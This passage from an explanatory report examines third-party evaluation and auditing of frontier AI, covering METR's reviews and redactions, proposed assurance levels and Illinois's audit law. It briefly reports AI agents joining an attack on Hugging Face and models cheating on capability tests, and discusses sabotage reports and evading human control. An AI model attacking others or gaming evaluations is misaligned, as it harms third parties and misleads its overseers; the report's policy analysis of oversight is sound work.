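| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) and GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026) | Review and approve the text, and block conclusions that depended on private information | No change to conclusions or tone |
| Attack on Hugging Face (August 2026) | Redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms | Redactions, and edits that included emphasis and tone |
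| AI research at Anthropic (August to October 2026) | Redact non-public information, but not the overall conclusions about risk | Much of the most informative evidence came out |

OpenAI had only one reference removed from the gpt-oss review, and it concerned the missing thresholds. METR had compared the published paper with an earlier draft to show how OpenAI responded to METR's request for clear criteria. METR disclosed the cut and the reason for it, but readers still don't know what the comparison showed.

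METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check METR's evaluations of the two GPT models only for confidential information, although OpenAI's legal right to review them was broader. METR discloses this and warns the public not to rely on the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation as "robust formal oversight". An informal understanding is only really tested when an evaluator wants to publish something the company would prefer to suppress.

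In the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI allowed the public report to quote only thirty passages of the agents' reasoning verbatim, although the private report had contained more than a hundred. The investigators paraphrased some of the others in curly brackets, so readers can tell which words are the agents' own. OpenAI also removed some context about how the research model was trained and used, which readers would need to understand why the agents behaved as they did.

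### Whether companies act on what evaluators find

An audit does little good if the developer ignores it. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a November 2026 Belfer Center study by Stephen Casper and three colleagues, looked for public evidence of what companies had done in response to evaluations. The researchers collected 449 reports published by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings.

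They classed 211 of these as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that could pose a credible safety hazard under the companies' own safety policies. Of those, 179 met the study's criteria for a significant risk. The researchers looked for a specific and proportionate response to each, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a limit on access. They counted a response only if the company had publicly documented it and explicitly linked it to the evaluation. They found none for 154 of the 179 findings, or 86%.

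Governments did little more. The researchers found some effect on policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one case involved binding action.

Companies may have ignored fewer than 86% of the findings, because a company that fixed a problem quietly or without crediting the evaluator would count as not having responded. The researchers also had to judge whether a response was proportionate to the risk, and others might judge differently. But an outsider can't tell whether a company fixed a problem secretly or didn't fix it, and the study is good evidence that companies rarely leave a public record that would show which happened.

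OpenAI listed in the gpt-oss model card which recommendations it had adopted. Anthropic revised its sabotage report after METR's questions and suggested steps to reduce the pressure on its future models' reasoning. In both cases METR commented on a draft before publication, when changes are easy to make. A company has more to lose when an evaluator finds a fault in a product it already sells.

### Whether dependence on access softens the findings

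METR can see private evidence only if a company invites it in, and a company that dislikes a report need not invite it again. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluations of models, and METR carried out 12 of them in partnership with the developer. The three without any company involvement were all of Chinese models, from DeepSeek and Alibaba. Beth Barnes, who founded METR in 2022, had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*

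The best evidence that dependence on AI companies affects METR's reports comes from METR itself. In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues explain that METR relies on strong working relationships with companies, that they knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting investigators in future, and that these considerations "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction. They also changed the report's emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback, whereas METR had explicitly said it did not change the tone of its GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation after OpenAI's review.

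The investigators reply that they stand by their substantive claims and conclusions. They say OpenAI was very forthcoming with answers and data, and they want companies to have fewer reasons not to share information about such incidents voluntarily. METR also defends the terms of its pre-release evaluations. It thinks it is reasonable for developers to check reports for confidential information, and it supports trying out third-party evaluations without the extra friction of formal oversight.

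METR has published unwelcome findings, which it would have had little reason to do if it mainly wanted to please the companies it reviews. It reported that OpenAI would not reveal its thresholds, that 700 of OpenAI's agents had joined in an attack, and that Anthropic had overstated parts of its case. Cotra, who works at METR but commented on her colleagues' assessment of Anthropic as a reader, wrote that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own policy.

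This record is fairly good evidence that METR doesn't suppress its main conclusions. It is weaker evidence that METR doesn't soften its criticisms, because readers can't see which ones it toned down. Readers could judge this better if METR showed its first drafts to an outside party, or published them once the information in them was no longer sensitive.

One online critic of the Hugging Face investigation blamed OpenAI, not METR, for setting restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent inquiry. The critic wanted a law that would give investigators the kind of access American transport accident investigators have after serious incidents. The Belfer Center researchers compared AI evaluators with oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and reached a similar view. They recommend formal rules for access, for how companies respond to findings, and for how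 companies prove they have fixed the problem. A legal right to return would give evaluators less reason to worry about being invited back.

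## Rules for auditors: a proposal for assurance levels and Illinois's audit law

METR negotiated its terms with each company, and any of those companies could decline to invite it back. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes standard rules for such work, so that readers can tell how much an audit proves. Illinois law will require the largest developers to be audited every year from 2028, under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315).

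### What the proposal means by an audit

Under the proposal, an auditor verifies a developer's safety and security claims and evaluates its systems and practices against relevant standards. Both tasks require "deep, secure access to non-public information." CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2 and Agarwal's tests of Kimi K3 would not be audits in this sense, because neither tester had the developer's private records.

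The proposal covers four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the model, theft or tampering, and social harms such as addiction to AI. It asks auditors to judge the whole company, because accurate findings about one model can give a false impression of the company as a whole. An auditor may test the main product while the company runs a riskier model internally. The company may loosen a filter after the audit. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still do harm as part of an agent with many tools. A company may also protect its public service well but leave the model's weights exposed to thieves, who could run the model without the filters the auditor tested.

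For example, most of the agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face were copies of an unreleased research model, which an audit of OpenAI's public products would not have covered.

Several of the paper's 48 authors work for organisations that could gain from more auditing, including METR, Apollo Research and the product-testing company UL Solutions. According to the paper, not every author endorses every claim in it.

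### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At higher levels, the auditor takes less on trust and examines more of the company.

| Level | Duration | Access | Claims covered | Confidence gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, with filters on and off; written statements from the company | Claims about one system | No glaring problems, if the company's statements are true |
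| AAL-2 (moderate) | Months at least | Some of the model's internals; samples of training and test logs; safety documents; staff interviews | One or more systems, and the company practices behind them | Would reveal carelessness and selective reporting, but not a long-running cover-up |
| AAL-3 (high) | Several years | All of the model's internals; continuous monitoring; authority to examine any system or decision | The whole company | Would reveal most concealment, but perhaps not very sophisticated deception |
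| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous | Tamper-evident records; hardware checks; unannounced inspections by several separate teams | The whole company, including any secret training | Holds even if the company is trying to deceive the auditors |

At AAL-1, an auditor might report that in three weeks of testing she found no evidence that a model could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, she could add that she had repeated some of the company's tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure. At AAL-3, she could rule out undisclosed training runs above an agreed size. AAL-4 draws on arms control, and the paper suggests that the United States and China might need it to verify an agreement on AI safety.

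The paper recommends AAL-1 now as a minimum for all frontier AI, which it defines as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. It recommends AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies, which might be those that, within the past year, produced a system less than three months behind the best at the time.

By rough estimates, an AAL-1 audit might cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the two highest levels several million dollars a year. In January 2026, the authors thought AAL-1 was already achievable and AAL-2 would be by about the middle of the year, given some investment. They called AAL-3 at least very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible then. With significant investment, they suggested, AAL-3 might be achievable in early 2027 at the earliest and AAL-4 in late 2027, but they described both dates as uncertain.

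The main obstacle is that an auditor may not know what is missing from the records she receives. For example, an employee could carry a model's weights out of a data centre on a USB stick. To rule out secret training, the auditor would need a trustworthy account of how the company had used all its computing power, which is hard to produce.

Findings also go out of date. The proposal would tie each finding to stated conditions, such as the model version and its filters, and downgrade it when those conditions change. Auditors might examine a company's safety culture once or twice a year, review its models at each major release, and use software to watch the live product for changes.

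METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which relied on unverified statements from OpenAI, resembles an AAL-1 audit. METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report came closer to AAL-2, because METR saw the unredacted argument and began to interview staff. SecureBio's assessment of GPT-6 Astra was shorter than the few weeks typical of an AAL-1 audit.

The levels are still sketches, so two auditors could disagree about which level an audit had reached. A company would have a reason to prefer the more generous auditor.

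### A more exact scale for access

Charnock and colleagues, two of whom also worked on *Frontier AI Auditing*, give a more exact scale for tests of dangerous capabilities. Their Access Level 1 (AL1) combines black-box access with minimal information about the model, and might suit a minor update. AL2 adds access to some of the model's internals and substantial information, and is for a model significantly more capable than the last. AL3 gives the evaluator access to all the internals and comprehensive information, and might suit a step change in ability or a case in which the company will use the results to decide whether to release the model.

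An evaluator with excellent access can still run out of time. Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The two scales are easy to confuse, and their levels don't correspond. Brundage and colleagues class the model's raw scores for possible next words as black-box access and include them in AAL-1. Charnock and colleagues class such scores as grey-box access, which belongs to their AL2. An audit report should therefore give both the level and an exact list of what the auditor could see and do.

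### Why the proposal sets open-weight models aside

Brundage and colleagues limit their proposal to closed models. They designed it largely to overcome access problems, many of which disappear when anyone can download the weights. The safeguards and company procedures that an auditor would assess are also quite different for open-weight models, because the developer can't control how other people run them.

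This is a good reason to use different methods for open-weight models, but a weaker reason to leave their developers out of audits. Only an audit of Z.ai, for example, could settle whether it tested GLM-5.2 for safety before release. Open-weight models can also be close enough to the best closed ones to count as frontier AI. The paper's limit is a year behind, and UK AISI estimates that open-weight models trail by well under a year in cyber ability.

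### Which developers Illinois covers

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law on July 6, 2026. It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training used more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A developer of such a model must hire an auditor if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Smaller frontier developers must publish basic information about their models and report serious incidents, but they don't need an audit.

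According to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* (2026), only a few models exceed the computing threshold today, but analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The law applies to developers anywhere if people in Illinois can use their models. It doesn't exempt open-weight models, so their developers also need an audit if they pass both thresholds.

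The law covers a narrower range of harms than Brundage and colleagues' proposal. It concerns "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve a model that gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, evades human control, or commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. An auditor would have no duty under the law to examine whether a chatbot encourages self-harm.

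### What the Illinois auditor must examine

The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with Section 10 of the Act, which requires the developer to publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must explain how the developer decides that a model is dangerous, reduces the danger, uses outside assessors, protects model weights and manages risks from models it uses internally. The developer must also publish summaries of its risk assessments when it releases a model, and regularly send summaries of its assessments of internal use to the state.

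None of this sets a maximum level of risk for models. The auditor would check whether a company followed its own framework, so a company that set a lax threshold and kept to it could get a good report. A critic of the company might care more about whether the framework was strict enough.

Section 10 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them in good faith and on reasonable grounds. If a system card states that a model scored below the company's threshold for help with biological weapons, an auditor checking compliance with the whole section would have reason to ask for the test results behind that statement. The law doesn't specify how closely the auditor must examine them, so that will depend largely on the first few audits.

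The audit clause doesn't mention Section 15, which covers incident reports. An auditor would check whether the framework explains how the company responds to incidents, but has no explicit duty to check that the company reported them to the state.

The audit report must state whether the developer "substantially complied", describe any material deviations and recommend improvements. It must also assess the developer's internal controls, name the people who worked on the audit, disclose conflicts of interest, explain the method and carry the lead auditor's signature. These rules would fill some of the gaps that Staufer and colleagues found in existing evaluation reports. But the law doesn't require the auditor to state her fee, explain how the developer chose her, or give a level of assurance.

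The auditor gets access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of the documents the company publishes under the Act. The company can make her read them on its premises and restrict note-taking. The law does not explicitly give her the right to test a model or interview staff. She could argue that both are necessary, but the company could reply that "materials" means documents.

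### Who may do the audit, and who sees it

An auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay may not depend on the result.

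The state doesn't license auditors or approve the developer's choice. The rules are also vague on the most important points. Brundage and colleagues found no universally accepted criteria for auditing frontier AI that were detailed enough to use. The Act doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a consulting contract would disqualify an auditor. For example, it would be hard to tell whether Accenture, which already helps promote Anthropic's products to businesses, could audit Anthropic under this law.

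*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes adding stricter rules. A lead auditor could not own shares in the company she audits. People who moved between an auditor and a developer would face a waiting period, and auditors would have to keep consulting work separate. Recent employees of AI companies could still help with specific technical questions, because excluding them might leave too few experts.

The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. The developer may redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what it removed and why, as far as it safely can. METR's experience suggests that such redactions could remove much of the evidence a reader would want.

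The law does not make clear whether officials can see the full report. The clause on their access refers to a report "with redactions", but another clause exempts unredacted copies in the state's possession from freedom-of-information requests, which suggests officials might have them. If officials see only what the public sees, nobody outside the company and its auditor can judge whether the redactions were justified.

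The law also protects employees who deal with serious safety incidents if they report a violation to the state, so one who knew that the company had misled its auditor could safely tell the state.

### Penalties and dates

The state can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Violations include skipping the audit, failing to publish the report, making forbidden statements about risk and breaking the developer's own framework. Only the attorney general can bring a case. The law sets no penalty for a careless auditor and doesn't require the developer to follow the auditor's recommendations.

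The maximum fine for a first violation is less than 0.2% of a covered developer's annual revenue and about the price of an AAL-2 audit. A company that skipped its first audit might therefore lose no money, but it would risk bad publicity and a larger fine the next time.

The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the duties to have a framework and an annual audit begin a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). A developer that first qualifies after that has 90 days before the audit duty applies. The law sets a deadline for publishing the audit report once the developer has it, but not for finishing the audit, so the first reports may appear in late 2028 or later.

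The law firm Latham & Watkins found no audit duty comparable to Illinois's in California or New York law. However, WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reported that New York requires a single audit when a developer first becomes large enough. The law firm's account is probably more reliable, and Mondaq also describes the Illinois audit requirement as the first of its kind.

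### A federal law could replace the Illinois audit

Congress may change the rules before the first audit takes place. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas, including third-party audits. But on November 19 Lori Trahan, one of its two sponsors, released an outline that would preserve state laws more protective than the federal one. She had not released the full text by November 29, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

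Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that, under the outline, someone would have to decide which law was more protective. That could be difficult if, for example, a federal audit went deeper than the Illinois one but took place only every two years.

The Illinois law lets a developer comply by following a federal law instead, if the state agency has designated that federal law as equivalent. The federal law must require independent audits at least as strict as those in Illinois. Those audits must also cover incident reporting, even though the Illinois audit clause leaves it out.

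At a debate in December, Matt Schruers of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, argued for one national standard that companies could follow in every state. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, objected to a proposed three-year limit on state laws because AI changes quickly (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

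### California's bills, the EU code and the White House accord

Two California bills from 2025 would regulate auditing without requiring developers to be audited. SB 813 would let the state approve private bodies to certify AI developers, and would give certified developers some protection in lawsuits over harm. AB 1405 would create a public register of AI auditors and a way to report misconduct by them. In July 2026, Latham & Watkins found no audit duty in California comparable to Illinois's.

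SB 813 would give companies a strong reason to seek certification, but also to choose the least demanding certifier. Brundage and colleagues warn that broad protection from lawsuits in return for shallow audits would leave almost everyone worse off. The Illinois law has no register of auditors and no procedure for complaints about them, and AB 1405 would address both gaps.

Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to independent external evaluations of their models, including after release, as far as they can find qualified evaluators. Signing is voluntary, but it helps a company show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. As of January 2026, Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed.

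The code focuses on models, so an EU evaluator is more likely to test what a model can do. The Illinois audit mainly checks whether a company follows its procedures, so it is more likely to reveal that the company ignored its own rules. The code requires "appropriate" access for evaluators, which could mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues match these three standards to AL1, AL2 and AL3, but that is their interpretation, and the code does not define the standards so precisely.

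On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord that provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The accord has no legal force, so a company that dismissed its auditor would risk only embarrassment. It could still be useful before 2028, particularly at xAI, which the Future of Life Institute gave an F for safety.

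### When the company pays its auditor

The Illinois law lets a developer choose and pay its auditor. Even if the auditor's fee doesn't depend on the result, she may hope the developer will hire her again next year.

The best-known warning for auditors comes from accounting. In 2000, the energy company Enron paid the accounting firm Arthur Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services, including consulting. Andersen approved accounts that hid large debts, and Enron went bankrupt in December 2001. Andersen's staff had destroyed documents about Enron, and in 2002 a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then the firm had lost its clients.

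As Enron's auditor, Andersen would probably have passed Illinois's test of independence, unless its consulting contract with Enron counted as a financial interest. A limit on how much an auditor can earn from one client wouldn't have disqualified it either. Brundage and colleagues mention that other fields use limits of 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees, and Enron brought in less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue. But the partners who dealt with Enron depended on it far more than the firm did.

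Congress responded in 2002 by barring auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to companies they audit. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects and disciplines auditors. These reforms reduced the conflict of interest but did not remove it, because listed companies still pay their own auditors. Brundage and colleagues want a body similar to the Board for AI.

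AI auditors have more reason than accountants to please their clients. Only a few companies build frontier models, so an AI auditor who loses a client has far fewer others to turn to than an accountant would. She may also lose access to information she needs for research.

Under a pooled levy, every covered developer would pay into a fund that pays the auditors, so no auditor would be paid directly by the company it audits. If ten developers each needed a $1 million audit, the levy would cost them less than 0.2% of their combined revenue. Illinois already charges large developers a share of the cost of administering the law, so it could collect the levy in a similar way. But a levy would do little if companies still chose their auditors, because auditors would still want to be chosen again.

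A regulator could assign auditors from an approved list, perhaps at random, so that no company could shop for a lenient one. But the list would be short. A specialist in biological risks may be a poor choice to audit a company's computer security, and the best candidate may have worked for the company last year, so the regulator would need to assign teams and check them for conflicts of interest.

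An experiment in India suggests that these changes can work. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied pollution audits of factories in Gujarat. Factories usually chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. False reports of compliance fell by about 80%, and the factories polluted less.

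The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much a levy or assignment would achieve alone. Repeat measurements probably work better for smoke than for AI safety, because a second inspector can measure the same chimney, while two experts may disagree about whether a model's test results are worrying. A second auditor could still rescore a sample of logs or check that a company had run a test it described.

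Publicly funded auditors would not depend on developers at all. UK AISI has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, which shows that a government can build a substantial team. But a government auditor may depend on politicians instead, and CAISI's work on Chinese models shows how national interest can raise doubts about an audit. Taxpayers would also bear costs that the companies can easily afford.

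Brundage and colleagues suggest that insurers could pay too, since they lose money if they underestimate a risk. That makes sense for ordinary business losses, but is less convincing for a catastrophe that would cost more than any insurer could pay. Some insurers are already excluding harm caused by AI from their coverage.

The proposal doesn't recommend any one of these arrangements, but at AAL-3 it would require someone other than the audited company to pay. An Illinois audit that the developer pays for could therefore reach AAL-2 at most. A levy, with a regulator assigning the auditors, looks like the best next step, because the company would control neither the fee nor the choice of auditor, and taxpayers wouldn't have to pay.

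### Whether audits should be compulsory

Critics of mandatory audits argue that the methods aren't ready. WTOP News reported that TechNet, a technology industry group, objected that Illinois would require private auditors to make "highly subjective determinations". METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol supports this concern, since its estimate of the model's time horizon depended heavily on how METR counted cheating. If one choice can change a measurement that much, an auditor could probably justify whichever answer the client preferred.

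The objection is weaker against the audit that Illinois requires, because an auditor doesn't need a perfect measure of danger to establish whether a company ran the tests in its framework, who approved a release and whether a published summary matches the internal results. The auditor must still judge what counts as "substantial" compliance, but financial auditors make similar judgements. This kind of audit leaves the hardest scientific questions unanswered.

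Cost is a poor objection to the Illinois law. Even a $1 million audit would cost a covered developer less than 0.2% of its revenue, though its staff would also have to spend time on the audit. The cost would matter far more if lawmakers extended the duty to small companies. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that a startup might abandon a product if it couldn't afford even a basic audit. Schruers makes a related point about small businesses facing different rules in each state, but few of them would have $500 million in revenue.

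False reassurance is a more serious danger. Customers may read "substantially complied" as "safe", when it could mean that the company followed a weak framework. Enron's investors would have been more careful if they had known how unreliable Andersen's approval was. Companies may also concentrate on whatever auditors check and neglect the rest.

Auditors can reduce this danger by stating what they examined, what they accepted without checking, and when their findings expire. In *Assessing AI* (2025), the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, recommends matching an assessment's scope and independence to its purpose. By that standard, the Illinois audit is suited to checking whether a company keeps its promises. Someone deciding whether to use a model in a hospital would need a different assessment, with tests of the model in that setting.

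There may also be too few auditors. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full time on specialised safety evaluations of frontier AI. METR has between 21 and 50 staff, and Apollo Research has 15 to 20. If twelve developers each needed ten auditors for four months, that would take 40 people working full time for a year. That is a large part of the supply, and many of the others work for governments or are busy with other projects. A sudden rise in demand could encourage firms to rush audits and use inexperienced staff.

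Illinois has reduced the problem by covering only the largest developers and leaving almost 18 months between the signing and the first audits. Brundage and colleagues think the industry could probably achieve broad coverage at the lower assurance levels, partly by training academics and combining specialists with large professional firms. They also propose accreditation, which would make it harder for unqualified firms to do the audits. Illinois requires only "demonstrated competence", so a developer could hire a large accounting firm with a few AI specialists and argue that the firm qualified.

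Auditors may also refuse the riskiest clients, because they have much less money than the developers, and a developer could sue them over a report that made its share price fall. Brundage and colleagues propose a safe harbour for auditors who follow best practice, as long as somebody remains responsible for any harm. The Illinois law gives auditors no such protection.

The best argument for mandatory audits is that voluntary ones only reach the companies that agree to them. OpenAI and Anthropic, which have given METR private evidence, both supported the Illinois bill, so they may have had less to fear from it than their competitors. A careful company may also be tempted to stop paying for audits if its rivals don't pay for them. A mandatory audit applies to all of these companies, but Illinois will need stronger rules on who chooses the auditor and what officials may read before the public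 can trust the results much.
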